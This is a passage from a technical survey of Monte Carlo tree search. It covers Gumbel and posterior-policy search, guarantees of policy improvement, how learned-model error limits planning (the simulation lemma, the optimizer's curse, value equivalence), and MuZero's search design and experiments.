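AlphaZero and its relatives choose moves from the visit shares and train their networks to imitate those shares. Grill and colleagues argue that the exact solution is better for both purposes when the budget is small. If a trial discovers a very good continuation, the exact solution changes at once, but the visit shares need many more trials to reflect it. After five trials the shares are also coarse, since each one is a multiple of 20%. In an Atari game with 18 actions, five trials leave at least 13 actions unvisited, and the network learns nothing new about them.

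They therefore used the exact solution in three places. The program samples its real move from this solution instead of from the visit shares, and the network trains on it instead of on the visit shares. At every node during the search, the program also samples an action from it instead of taking the one with the highest PUCT score.

The baseline was a scaled-down MuZero, which uses AlphaZero's search inside a learned model. On the Atari game Ms. Pacman, averaged over eight training runs, the new version did much better with five trials per move. The two reached similar levels from about 24 trials, and the new version was marginally ahead at 50. With five trials, most of the gain came from the new training target, which fits the argument about coarse shares. With 50, it came mostly from sampling during the search, possibly because nodes deep in the tree get few visits even when the root gets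 many.

On four simulated robot tasks, the final scores differed clearly on only one (644 against 533 on Walker Run) and by at most 16 points on the others. Grill and colleagues had tuned all the settings for MuZero, so if anything the comparison favours MuZero.

### Optimised posterior policies

The exact solution for a node depends only on its prior, its action values and its number of trials. In *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, Frankston and Howard (2026) use this to remove step-by-step selection from their algorithm, RMCTS.

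1. A state with N trials spends one on a network evaluation, which gives a prior and a value.
2. It divides the other N − 1 among its actions in proportion to the prior, rounding at random. Each next state does the same with its share.
3. Working back from the leaves, the program computes the exact solution at each state, which Frankston and Howard call the optimised posterior policy. The state's value is the average of its action values under this policy, with the network's own value counted as one trial.

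In their example, going left from the root gives 1, and going right leads to a second choice between −3 and 2. The prior is uniform, so averaging under it would value right at −0.5 and choose left. With 1,003 trials and c = 1, RMCTS gives the 2 a probability of 99.6% at the second choice, so right is worth 1.98 and has a probability of 98.4% at the root. The backup therefore avoids most of the dilution that affects plain averages.

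RMCTS is faster because it sets the whole allocation in advance, which lets the network evaluate all positions at the same depth in one batch. PUCT has to finish one trial before it can choose the next, so the network evaluates positions one by one. The table gives the time per root position for PUCT and then for RMCTS.

| Setting | 32 trials | 256 trials | 2,048 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, one position | 13 ms → 1.9 ms | 98 ms → 4.2 ms | 790 ms → 14 ms |
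| Dots-and-Boxes, one position | 13 ms → 3.3 ms | 93 ms → 6.7 ms | 730 ms → 10 ms |
| Othello, 64 positions at once | 0.58 ms → 0.19 ms | 5.3 ms → 1.1 ms | 63 ms → 8.5 ms |

With 256 trials each, RMCTS lost a 64-game Othello match to PUCT by an average of 4.0 discs per game. With 512 trials against PUCT's 256, it won by an average of 7.2 discs and took 0.18 seconds per game, compared with PUCT's 2.3. Frankston and Howard attribute the loss at equal trials to RMCTS's fixed allocation, which cannot shift trials towards moves that turn out well. They report that networks trained with RMCTS reached the same quality in about a third of the time. The match was short and they give no margins of error, but the speed differences are too large for that to matter.

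They also considered swapping the two arguments of the KL divergence, which would give the softmax formula. They find it appealing and easy to compute, but suspect it penalises the least favoured actions too much.

### Gumbel search at the root

Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, still chose the softmax version. They first show how search can fail when it has fewer trials than actions. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 0 and 1, and the prior gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. Sampling from the prior earns 0.2 on average. A search that spends two trials on the two most probable actions never tries the third and earns 0, which is worse than not searching. AlphaZero adds random noise to the prior at the root so that it tries other moves, but the noise can also worsen a prior that was already right.

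Gumbel AlphaZero, and its counterpart with a learned model, Gumbel MuZero, replace this step.

1. The program draws a standard Gumbel number g(a) for every root action and keeps the m actions with the highest g(a) + ln π₀(a). By the Gumbel trick, the top action is a random draw from the prior, and the m together are a sample without replacement.
2. Sequential Halving divides the n trials among these m actions. With m = 16 and n = 200, each round gets about 50 trials, which means roughly three visits to each of 16 actions, six to each of eight, twelve to each of four and 25 to each of two.
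3. After each round, the program drops the half with the lowest g(a) + ln π₀(a) + σ(q̂(a)), where q̂(a) is the average result so far and

σ(q̂(a)) = (50 + the largest visit count at the node) · c_scale · q̂(a)

4. It plays the last action left.

Step 3 reuses the Gumbel numbers from step 1. Drawing fresh numbers would count the prior twice, once in choosing the m actions and again in choosing among them.

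In the example with two trials, the good action is in the sample with probability 49%, compared with 36% for two independent draws from the prior. When it is in the sample, the search almost always selects it, so the expected reward rises from 0.2 to about 0.49.

The function σ acts as an inverse temperature. With c_scale = 1, the setting for board games, the temperature is about 0.02 at the start and falls as visits accumulate. An action whose value is 0.1 higher then outweighs one whose prior is 160 times as large. On Atari, Danihelka and colleagues set c_scale to 0.1, which gives the prior much more influence. In Beam Rider, where the screen doesn't show everything that matters, large values of c_scale lowered scores.

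The search must also produce a training target for all the actions, including those it never visited. The program fills in the missing values with an estimate of v, the average value of the actions under the prior. These are the completed Q-values, and the improved policy is

π′(a) proportional to π₀(a) exp(σ(completed Q(a)))

This prior-weighted softmax solves the KL(y, π₀) problem. Suppose the two trials in the example visited actions 1 and 3, so that the completed values are 0, 0.2 and 1. With c_scale = 0.1, the improved policy gives the three actions probabilities of 1.5%, 2.4% and 96.1%. Action 2 keeps some probability even though it was not visited, whereas visit shares would give it none.

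In practice v is unknown, so the program estimates it by mixing the network's value for the state with the prior-weighted average of the visited actions' values. This average gets more weight as the number of visits grows.

Below the root, the basic version still uses PUCT. A fuller version computes π′ at each node and takes the action with the largest π′(a) − N(a)/(1 + N), so its visit counts follow π′, just as PUCT's follow the other solution. Danihelka and colleagues avoid random draws below the root because these add variance to the value estimates. The fuller version was only slightly better than the basic one on 9 × 9 Go.

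### The policy-improvement guarantee

Danihelka and colleagues prove the guarantee for a single decision in which one visit to an action reveals its value q(a) exactly. For any prior, any values and any number of trials n from 1 to K, with one visit to each of the n sampled actions, the recommended action A satisfies

E[q(A)] ≥ Σ π₀(a) q(a), summing over all actions

The right-hand side is the expected value of the prior policy without any search. The proof fixes one set of Gumbel numbers and compares two actions. Let B be the action with the highest g + ln π₀, which is a draw from the prior, and let A be the action that wins after the program adds σ(q). B is always in the sample. If A and B differ, A had the lower score before σ(q) was added and the higher score after, so σ(q(A)) exceeds σ(q(B)), and q(A) exceeds q(B) because σ is increasing. So q(A) is never less than q(B), and averaging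 over the Gumbel numbers gives the inequality. With n = 1, A and B are the same action and there is no gain.

A similar proof covers the training target, π′. If the visited values and v are exact, π′ gives more weight to visited actions that are better than average and less to those that are worse, so its expected value is at least as high as the prior's.

The proof of improvement assumes exact action values, and with wrong values Gumbel search can do worse than the prior. Suppose the prior gives equal probability to two actions worth 0.6 and 0.5, but the value network swaps the two values. The prior earns 0.55 on average. After two trials with c_scale = 1, Gumbel search picks the worse action 99.4% of the time and earns about 0.501. The expected estimated value rises, as the proof guarantees, but the real value falls. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* also notes that improvement measured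 with approximate search values does not by itself guarantee real improvement.

Noise in the averages and an approximate v have the same effect. So the guarantee doesn't strictly cover the programs Danihelka and colleagues tested, which use network values and, at larger budgets, Sequential Halving over noisy averages.

### Results with two trials

In their 2022 experiments, Danihelka and colleagues trained programs on 9 × 9 Go with 2, 4, 16, 32 or 200 trials per move and tested the networks with 800. MuZero failed to learn with 16 trials or fewer, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with two. On Ms. Pacman, averaged over ten training runs, MuZero failed with four trials or fewer and Gumbel MuZero again learned with two. With at most 18 trials on Atari, Gumbel MuZero visits each sampled action once without Sequential Halving, so the gain there comes from sampling with Gumbel numbers.

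On 9 × 9 Go, when the training hardware was not the bottleneck, each training step ran 11.3 times as fast with 16 trials per move as with 200, and 24.3 times as fast with four. With 400 trials per move on full-size Go, Gumbel MuZero matched or exceeded MuZero. Danihelka and colleagues conclude that the changes help most when trials are scarce relative to actions, and that AlphaZero's original search works well when trials are plentiful.

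### A limit, a rate, or an improvement

The theorems about UCT and softmax search concern what happens as the budget grows, while this one holds at any budget.

| Promise | Example | After n trials | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A limit | UCT on a finite tree | simple regret eventually goes to zero | true rewards at the end of each path |
| A rate | UCT with a polynomial bonus; BTS | error of order 1/√n; regret at most C exp(−kn) | the same, with constants that can make n astronomical |
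| An improvement | Gumbel search at the root | at least as good on average as the prior | exact values for the visited actions |

With two trials and 362 legal moves, the first two guarantees are vacuous. The third is not, but it limits the loss relative to the prior rather than the best action. If the only good action has a prior of 0.1%, two trials raise the expected reward only from about 0.001 to 0.002.

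More trials do not necessarily close that gap. In most of their Go experiments, Danihelka and colleagues sample at most 16 root moves. If the best of the 362 moves is not among them, that search cannot recommend it, however long it runs. Gumbel search with a fixed m is therefore not consistent, even with a perfect model. It relies on training to raise the prior of good moves from one game to the next, and on fresh Gumbel numbers to bring in different moves in each search.

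### What current systems use

Weichart calls PUCT the de facto standard, while *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* describes the Gumbel version as canonical among modern searches. The particle method samples its parallel paths at random, because a deterministic rule would send them all to the same leaf. It draws actions from a flattened version of the softmax π′ to make the paths more varied, then weights the results to correct for the flattening.

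Recent applications often choose Gumbel search to save trials. *PolarZero* (2025) uses it to reduce the computation needed for self-play in designing components of error-correcting codes. *Planning in Branch-and-Bound* (2025) uses it inside an exact solver for combinatorial optimisation, where the actions can far outnumber the trials. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) also uses it to save trials.

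With language models, the advantage appeared at large budgets instead. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) compared PUCT with Gumbel search on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on Game24, where the player must make 24 from four numbers. The search built each answer line by line, and a trained value network judged the partial answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over several search settings.

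| Budget | GSM8K: PUCT | GSM8K: Gumbel | Game24: PUCT | Game24: Gumbel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 56.0 | 55.1 | 74.4 | 71.6 |
| Medium | 56.7 | 57.9 | 84.3 | 83.4 |
| Large | 53.6 | 58.4 | 82.9 | 85.3 |

Ugadiarov and colleagues found that PUCT got worse with more search, putting most of its visits on a few actions and then picking the most visited one. Removing Sequential Halving from the Gumbel version lowered the GSM8K score by 4.7 points, and removing the Gumbel noise lowered it by 1.7. The language model was the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 2023, so the scores are far below those of current models. The decline under PUCT still shows that a guarantee for unlimited search budgets is of little use when a network supplies the values.

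Standard Gumbel search uses one temperature for all the actions at a node, set by the visit count of the most visited action, so it gives an estimate from one visit the same weight as an estimate from a hundred. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) gives each action its own temperature, τ₀(1 + s²/w), where s² is the estimated error variance of the action's advantage over the average and w is a constant that reflects how large such advantages usually are. If s² equals w after one visit and falls in inverse proportion to the number of visits, the temperature is 2τ₀ after one visit and 1.01τ₀ after a hundred.

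In Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration, uncertainty about an arm makes the player try it more often. Here uncertainty moves the action's probability back towards the prior.

On 9 × 9 Go, over five training runs per version, this change made Gumbel AlphaZero 108 Elo points stronger, equivalent to an expected score of about 65%. The lead grew to 277 points when the network also predicted a value for every action, an addition that weakened the standard version. In tests with fixed networks, the new version with these predictions beat every variant of PUCT and Gumbel search that Oren and colleagues tried, at every budget, in 9 × 9 Go and chess. Their derivation assumes that the errors in the action values average zero.

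## What a wrong model does to a planning guarantee

Gumbel search can do worse than its prior when the action values are wrong. UCT and softmax search have a similar weakness in a learned model, because their guarantees are only for finding the model's best action. The loss in the real environment then depends on how far the model's values are from the true ones.

### What the theorems assume

| Assumption | Where it matters | With a learned model |
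|---|---|---|
| Next states come with their true probabilities | all convergence proofs | fails |
| Rewards are correct on average | all convergence proofs | fails |
| The search reaches the horizon, or leaf values are exact | BTS, DENTS and MENTS search to the horizon; polynomial UCT needs exact leaf values for its error to vanish | usually fails, because a network scores the leaves |
| The model stays fixed | all convergence proofs | holds within one search, but not for a tree kept after the model is retrained |
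| Rewards are bounded | all convergence proofs | holds if the network's outputs are bounded |
| The best action is ahead by a positive gap | all the exponential rates | may hold, but the gap is the model's |

The assumption about leaves can fail even when the rules are known exactly, as in Go. Shah and colleagues account for this in their bound with the term γ^H ε₀, which more trials do not reduce. The assumptions about next states and rewards are specific to the model, and the bounds have no term for the error if they fail.

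### Search error plus model error

Write V^π for the real expected return of a policy π from the root, and V_m^π for its return in the model. Let π* be the best real policy and π̂ the policy that the search recommends. The real loss is then

V^π\* − V^π̂ = (V^π\* − V_m^π\*) + (V_m^π\* − V_m^π̂) + (V_m^π̂ − V^π̂)

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, use this identity for an agent that finds the best policy in the model, so the middle bracket is at most zero. With a finite budget, it is at most the simple regret inside the model, because π* cannot beat the model's own best policy there. Each of the other brackets is at most ε_V, the largest difference between real and modelled return over all policies. Therefore

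real loss ≤ simple regret in the model + 2ε_V

Simple regret here is defined for the whole recommended policy, following Painter and colleagues. Replacing returns with action values gives the same bound for the first action alone.

Only the regret inside the model depends on the budget. The expected real loss is at most C exp(−kn) + 2ε_V for BTS and O(1/√n) + 2ε_V for the repaired UCT. A faster rate stops mattering once the search error is small compared with the model error. If the constant in the UCT bound were 1, the bound on search error would match a model error of 0.1 after 100 trials, though the real constants are far larger.

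Recent papers split the error in similar ways. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) bounds the regret of a driving planner that samples candidate manoeuvres and scores them in a learned model. The bound uses the model's errors on just two candidates, the best one and the chosen one, and with more sampling only this model error remains. *Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning* (2026) splits the error of a PUCT search in a learned model into model bias, leaf-evaluation bias and random deviation. Controlling the random deviation requires the search to cover the root actions well enough, which PUCT may not do if the prior gives an action almost no probability. *Executable Agentic Memory for GUI Agent* (2026) divides the leaf error further, into noise in the training values and the network's error in fitting them. More training data reduces both errors,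 but more search does not.

*Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) defines model error as the lowest failure rate that any planner could reach with the same model, scoring rule and budget, and search error as the rest of the original planner's failure rate. Researchers can't try every planner, but any planner that fails less often than the original gives an upper limit on model error. If the original planner fails in 40% of episodes and another fails in 25%, model error is at most 25%, so search error accounts for at least 15 points.

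### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma turns errors in single predictions into a limit on ε_V. Suppose that for every state and action, the model's distribution over next states is within ε of the true one in total variation, which is the largest difference in probability that the two assign to any event. Then one can run the real process and the modelled one side by side, using shared random numbers, so that they separate with probability at most ε at each step. After t steps they are still together with probability at least (1 − ε)^t. While they are together they earn the same rewards, and afterwards their rewards differ by at most 1 per step, if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Over H steps,

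ε_V ≤ Σ [1 − (1 − ε)^t], summing over t = 0, …, H − 1

Since 1 − (1 − ε)^t is at most tε, this is at most ε H(H − 1)/2, the classic form of the lemma. An error of up to ε_R in each predicted reward adds at most H ε_R.

With 20 steps and ε = 0.01, the classic bound on the value error is 1.9 and the sharper one is 1.79. The real loss can therefore be up to 3.8, or 3.6 with the sharper bound, out of a possible total of 20, and more search cannot remove it. The table shows how the sharper bound grows with the horizon when ε stays at 0.01.

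| Steps | Highest possible return | Bound on value error | Bound on real loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 20 | 1.79 | 3.58 |
| 100 | 100 | 36.6 | 73.2 |
| 200 | 200 | 113 | vacuous |

A loss close to the bound can occur. Suppose an agent chooses one of two machines and runs it for 20 steps. The machine gives a reward of 1 per step until it breaks, and nothing afterwards. Machine A never breaks, but the model gives it a 1% chance of breaking after each step. Machine B has a 1.99% chance, but the model predicts 0.99%. Both predictions are off by 0.01. In the model, the expected total reward is 18.21 for A and 18.23 for B, so a perfect search chooses B. In reality, it is 20 for A and 16.63 for B, so the agent loses about 3.4.

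Lobel and Parr use a similar pair of states to prove that their bound for discounted rewards cannot be improved, even by a constant factor. A tighter bound therefore requires additional assumptions about the model or the problem.

Depth then has a cost as well as a benefit. Searching deeper shrinks the effect of leaf errors, but in a learned model each extra step also adds model error. Take γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, so that no return exceeds 20, and let ε₀ be the largest error of the value network. The side-by-side argument bounds the error of a search to depth D by

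3.19 (1 − 0.94^D) + ε₀ · 0.94^D

where 0.94 is roughly γ(1 − ε), and 3.19 is the bound for a model run forever. This is a weighted average, so searching deeper improves the bound only if the network's error is above 3.19. If it is 5, the bound falls to 4.5 at depth 5 and 3.7 at depth 20. If it is 1, the bound rises to 1.6 and then 2.6. The actual error may behave differently, but a deeper search in a learned model is not automatically a better one.

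### The rate belongs to the model's gap

The constants C and k in the exponential bounds for softmax search depend on the problem. Painter and colleagues' proof for BTS and DENTS and their temperature limit for MENTS both rely on the smallest gap in the problem that the program searches. When the program searches a learned model, the gaps are the model's, which can be larger or smaller than the real ones or have the wrong sign.

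Suppose two actions give a reward of 1 with true probabilities 0.55 and 0.50, and the model swaps the two probabilities. A planner samples each action equally often in the model and recommends the one with the higher average reward.

| Trials | Chance of recommending the better action | Expected real loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a random guess) | 50% | 0.025 |
| 100 | 31% | 0.035 |
| 1,000 | 6% | 0.047 |
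| 10,000 | 0.00003% | 0.050 |

The simple regret inside the model falls exponentially, in line with the theory, while the real loss rises to its maximum. A search rule with a better rate reaches that maximum sooner. The gap between the machines in the model is only about 0.017, so a short search that cannot distinguish them picks the good one half the time and loses about 1.7 on average, half as much as a perfect search.

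If the model's action values are all within ε_Q of the real ones, its best action is also the real best whenever the real gap exceeds 2ε_Q. A planner that is consistent in the model then also converges to the real best action, at a rate that depends on the model's gap, which is at least the real gap minus 2ε_Q. When the real gap is smaller, the model may rank the wrong action first, but choosing that action loses at most 2ε_Q. The simulation lemma alone guarantees little in the 20-step example, where the real gap would have to be at least 3.6 out of 20.

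More search can also hurt when the rules are exact. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, study artificial two-player games in which every position is a win or a loss, and a parameter sets how often a suboptimal move throws away a win. When suboptimal moves always do so, they prove that UCT gets worse with more search, even with a perfect evaluation function, if its exploration constant is at least √(N³ / (2 ln N)) for N trials. That is about 330 for 100 trials, so the search explores almost uniformly and averages over many blunders. In their experiments, UCT also got worse with more search under more ordinary settings. UCT eventually recovers in these games because the tree is finite and the outcomes are true, but more search in a wrong model never corrects the model's errors.

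### Why maximising picks out overrated actions

The error split allows for the worst case, but search tends to favor actions that the model overrates. It selects for high predicted value, and a prediction can be high because the action is good or because the model overestimates its value.

Even if the model is right on average about every action, the predicted value of the action the search picks is on average at least its true value. The picked action's predicted value is at least as high as that of the truly best action. The prediction for the best action is correct on average, and no action has a higher true value. Qu and colleagues state this result for their planner, and decision theorists call it the optimizer's curse.

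The size of the effect depends on how large the model's errors are relative to the true differences between plans. Suppose the true values of the candidate plans follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the model adds independent normal errors with standard deviation σ, and the search picks the plan with the highest prediction.

| Plans compared | σ = 1/3: real value | σ = 1/3: overrated by | σ = 3: real value | σ = 3: overrated by |
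|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.46 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 4.38 |
| 100 | 2.38 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 7.14 |
| 1,000 | 3.08 | 0.34 | 1.03 | 9.23 |

Comparing more plans finds better ones when the planner uses the accurate model. With the inaccurate model, going from 10 plans to 1,000 raises the predicted value by 5.4 but the real value by only 0.54. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) reports a similar effect for planners that use visual world models, where a larger search mostly lowers the predicted cost once errors are large. *CriticJEPA* (2026) reports it for a planner that improves its plan by gradient steps.

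In the table, more search never hurts because the errors are the same size everywhere. In practice, a model is less accurate on actions that are rare in its training data. Suppose an agent has one familiar action, worth 1, which the model predicts exactly, and many unfamiliar actions, all worth 0, which the model predicts with errors of standard deviation 0.5. If the errors make any unfamiliar action look better than the familiar one, the agent picks it and gets 0 instead of 1. This happens 21% of the time when the search includes 10 unfamiliar actions, 90% of the time with 100, and almost always with 1,000, so widening the search makes the agent do worse.

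The assumption of unbiased predictions can also fail in a helpful direction. *Searching Beyond the Data* (2026), a study of drafting teams for an online battle game, tested searches in simulated worlds where the true value of every team was known. Errors in the learned value function made the search's result 1.6 points worse, but when the researchers redrew the outcomes and refitted the model, the predicted value was no higher than the true one (0.6 points lower, with an interval from −1.8 to +0.2). One possible explanation is that fitting a model to noisy data often pulls extreme predictions towards the average. If the plans predicted to be worth 0.7 really are worth 0.7 on average, and likewise for every other prediction, choosing the highest of several independent predictions creates no bias, though the search can still miss better plans.

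### Whether softmax or averaging helps

The word "softmax" covers several operations here, and they have opposite effects on over-optimism. *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Boltzmann Softmax Updates* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2019) compares three ways to combine noisy action values into one state value. An average weighted by the softmax probabilities has the lowest bias, the maximum is in the middle, and the soft maximum that MENTS uses has the highest, because a weighted average cannot exceed the maximum and the soft maximum is never below it.

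The next table shows the results of several backups on ten actions at τ = 1, in two cases. In the first, all ten actions have a true value of 0 and the model adds a typical set of errors with standard deviation 1. In the second, the model is exact, one action is worth 3 and the other nine are worth 0.

| Backup | All worth 0, with errors | One worth 3, no errors |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0 | 3 |
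| Plain average | 0 | 0.30 |
| Soft maximum minus τ ln K (ANTS) | 0.38 | 1.07 |
| Softmax-weighted average | 0.72 | 2.07 |
| Maximum (BTS) | 1.54 | 3 |
| Soft maximum (MENTS) | 2.68 | 3.37 |

The backups that resist errors best also miss most of the value of a good action when only one action is good. *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (2018) proves that the softmax-weighted average never overestimates more than the maximum does, and that the difference shrinks as the temperature falls. It also finds that the average can leave the values too low.

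The softmax-weighted average can also magnify errors. For two actions with estimates of 2 and 0 at τ = 1, raising the higher estimate by 0.01 raises the average by 0.0109. If this happened at each of ten layers, an error at the bottom would more than double by the time it reached the root. The maximum and the soft maximum never increase the largest error among their inputs. Pan and colleagues solve the problem by letting the temperature fall to zero, and prove that repeated backups then converge to the optimal values.

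In a learned model, however, the optimal values are those of the model. When the temperature reaches zero, the backup becomes a maximum again, and the search selects whatever the model overestimates most. The same is true of any consistent search, whether it uses UCT or softmax selection. More trials don't correct this, because a network that overestimates a position gives it the same wrong score on every visit, and averaging over trials removes only the random noise between them. Averaging over different positions does cancel some independent errors, as it did in Go.

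Random selection on its own does little to change how optimistic a search is. For the same leaf values, BTS is as optimistic as any other search with a maximum backup, and its more varied trials may even find more overrated leaves.

Keeping the temperature above zero can reduce the damage from a wrong model, but the planner is then no longer consistent. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) tested a planner that samples action sequences and averages them with softmax weights. Lowering the temperature reduced the true return on all but one task when the reward function was learned from human preferences, but maintained or improved it on all but one when the planner used the true reward function. A penalty for leaving a reference policy, as in RENTS, can also reduce the damage if the reference policy stays close to the training data, but the agent then misses improvements that lie outside the data.

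Another option is to plan for the worst case. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* searches against a set of possible models, and its value estimate at the root converges at rate O(1/√n). If the set contains the real environment, a policy will do at least as well in reality as its worst-case value, so over-optimism disappears in the limit. But a set wide enough to be safe can make good actions look bad.

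### Value equivalence

Since the simulation lemma is already tight, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that improvement must come from the model's training objective. The lemma counts every wrong prediction, including ones that don't matter to the agent. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0.9 or one worth 0.1. A model that always predicts a made-up state worth 0.5 has the largest possible error in total variation, but it gives the action exactly the right value.

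Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea precise. For a policy π and a function v that gives each state a number, one backup computes

(T_π v)(s) = E[R(s, a) + γ v(s′)], with a drawn from π

Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same Bellman backup for every policy and function in those sets. Larger sets leave fewer equivalent models, and if the sets contain all policies and all functions, only the true model remains. With 10 states, 4 actions and known rewards, the transition probabilities have 360 free parameters. Requiring correct backups for every policy on five linearly independent functions leaves at most 200.

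This matters when the model is too small to represent everything. Grimm and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit transition probabilities, can miss a value-equivalent model even when one is available. In their experiments on small problems, training for value equivalence led to better policies than maximum likelihood, especially when the models had little capacity. Even in larger models, lower prediction error does not always mean better planning. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), the model with the lowest one-step prediction error of the three trained was the worst for long-horizon planning, although the models also differed in other ways.

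*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) requires only that a model give each policy its real long-run value. If the model does this for all deterministic policies, its best policy is also best in reality, even if it ignores details such as the background of an image. Leaving out a single policy can break the result, because that policy may be the only optimal one. In terms of the error split, the model has to value π* and π̂ correctly, but nobody knows either policy before the search.

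MuZero, for example, searches in a model trained to predict rewards, values and policies. Its training covers the action sequences that the agent plays, but its search also tries others.

The value equivalence result for deterministic policies covers a search with maximum backups, but not MENTS, whose soft values depend on random policies and on the entropy collected along the way. For example, a model may replace a hole that ends the episode with a square from which no reward is reachable. Every policy keeps its correct value of zero there, but MENTS collects an entropy bonus of up to τ ln K on each remaining step and may therefore head for the hole.

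### When the environment is random

MuZero and many of its successors use deterministic models, even for random environments. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proves that under mild continuity conditions, a deterministic model can predict the correct expected value one step ahead. The proof relies on there being a state whose value equals that expected value, which the model then predicts.

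A learned model can lead to a correct value estimate at one search depth and a wrong one at the next. Suppose an action reveals a coin, and the agent then earns 1 for naming the side that is showing, so the action is worth 1. A deterministic model predicts a single averaged state, and a value network can correctly score that state at 1. But if the model was trained on random guesses, it predicts a reward of 0.5 for either guess. Searching one step deeper therefore lowers the estimate to 0.5, and the agent prefers a safe alternative worth 0.8.

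A model that predicts random outcomes avoids this problem, but the standard training losses penalise this randomness. In the example with states worth 0.9 and 0.1, the usual loss is the squared difference between the value of a state sampled from the model and the value of the real next state. The correct random model has an expected loss of 0.32, and the deterministic prediction of 0.5 has a loss of 0.16. Voelcker and colleagues show that the extra loss is the variance of the model's own predictions. The program can estimate this variance by sampling the model at least twice, and subtracting it from the loss makes the correct model optimal.

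The value function needs a separate fix. *λ-models* (2023) had already shown that MuZero's value training can give wrong answers in stochastic environments even when the model is correct, because the loss pulls the value of a state sampled from the model towards the return from a different state that really occurred. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend the corrected loss for the model and ordinary value learning for the value function. On 1,000 small random problems, the corrected loss generally gave the lowest value error, except when the transitions were almost deterministic.

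## Agents that search in learned models: what the experiments show

The bounds for wrong models describe a worst case, in which more search only makes an agent more confident in its model's wrong predictions. Experiments show how close real agents come to it. Much of the evidence comes from MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari games without access to their rules.

### MuZero's search, step by step

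*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, which uses three neural networks. The representation network turns recent observations, such as the last 32 screens of an Atari game, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The dynamics network takes a hidden state and an action and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The prediction network takes a hidden state and returns a prior policy and a value.

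The program trains the three networks together on sequences of five moves. At each move, they learn to predict the reward that followed, the return from then on, and the share of visits each action received in the search the program ran there. The training does not require a hidden state to resemble a board or a screen.

Each trial has three steps.

1. Starting from the root's hidden state, the program picks actions by PUCT for as long as it stays inside the tree. It has stored the reward and next hidden state of every action it has already tried, so this step needs no network.
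2. At the first untried action, it calls the dynamics network once for a reward and a new hidden state, and the prediction network once for that state's prior and value.
3. It adds up the discounted rewards on the path and the new state's value, and averages the total into the estimate of every action it took.

The program removes illegal moves only at the root. Deeper in the tree, a trial can run past the end of a game, where the network has learned to keep predicting the final result. So even a trial that reaches the end of a game returns a prediction, whereas the convergence theorems for UCT and softmax search need true values at the ends of paths.

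The selection rule acts only in the first step. It takes the action with the highest

Q̄(s, a) + P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)) · [1.25 + ln((N(s) + 19,653) / 19,652)]

The bracketed term is 1.25 after 50 trials and 1.29 after 800, so over this range the rule is PUCT with a nearly constant c_puct. Every quantity in the score except the visit counts comes from a network.

Q̄ is the average result, rescaled so that the lowest value in the tree so far becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This lets one constant work across games with very different scores, which softmax searches with a fixed temperature still cannot do. But it also lets one bad prediction affect the whole tree. If the values in the tree run from 10 to 12, two actions that differ by 0.2 are 0.1 apart after rescaling. If the network then gives a new position a value of 30, the difference shrinks to 0.01, and the prior and the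 visit counts almost entirely determine the choice between the two actions until more trials bring that value down.

MuZero uses a softmax to choose actions only after the search. In training on Atari, it plays each action with probability proportional to N(a)^(1/T), where N(a) is the action's visit count and T is the temperature. This is a softmax over the logarithms of the visit counts. If three actions have 30, 15 and 5 visits, their probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10% at T = 1, and 94%, 6% and 0.07% at T = 0.25, the value used late in training.

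Schrittwieser and colleagues describe MuZero's search as one that "converges asymptotically to the optimal policy", citing Kocsis and Szepesvári. That result is for UCT with a correct model. MuZero uses a different bonus and a learned model, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

### Where more search stops helping

MuZero used 800 trials per move in the board games and 50 in Atari. In Go it ended slightly stronger than AlphaZero, which searches with the true rules. Schrittwieser and colleagues then gave both trained programs more time per move. MuZero matched AlphaZero at up to ten seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as the searches it had trained with, so any error in its learned model of Go was too small to show at these budgets.

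On Atari, the average score rose until about 100 trials per move and then levelled off, with a slight decline at much larger budgets. This pattern would be expected if the error consists of search error and model error, and Schrittwieser and colleagues also suspect that the Atari model is less accurate. The program played well even with a single trial, when it followed only its prior policy. By the end of training, the policy had learned most of what the search could add.

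MuZero could also train with little search. On Ms. Pacman, it learned an effective policy with six trials per move, fewer than the game's eight actions, although more trials gave much better scores.

### Which parts of the search matter

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) examines the components of MuZero on eight tasks: three games in the style of Pac-Man or Atari, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 9 × 9 Go and three simulated control problems. The standard search budget ranged from 10 trials per move in the simplest game to 150 in Go.

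Search can produce the targets that train the policy, choose moves during training, and choose moves at test time. The table gives median scores, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the full program scores 100.

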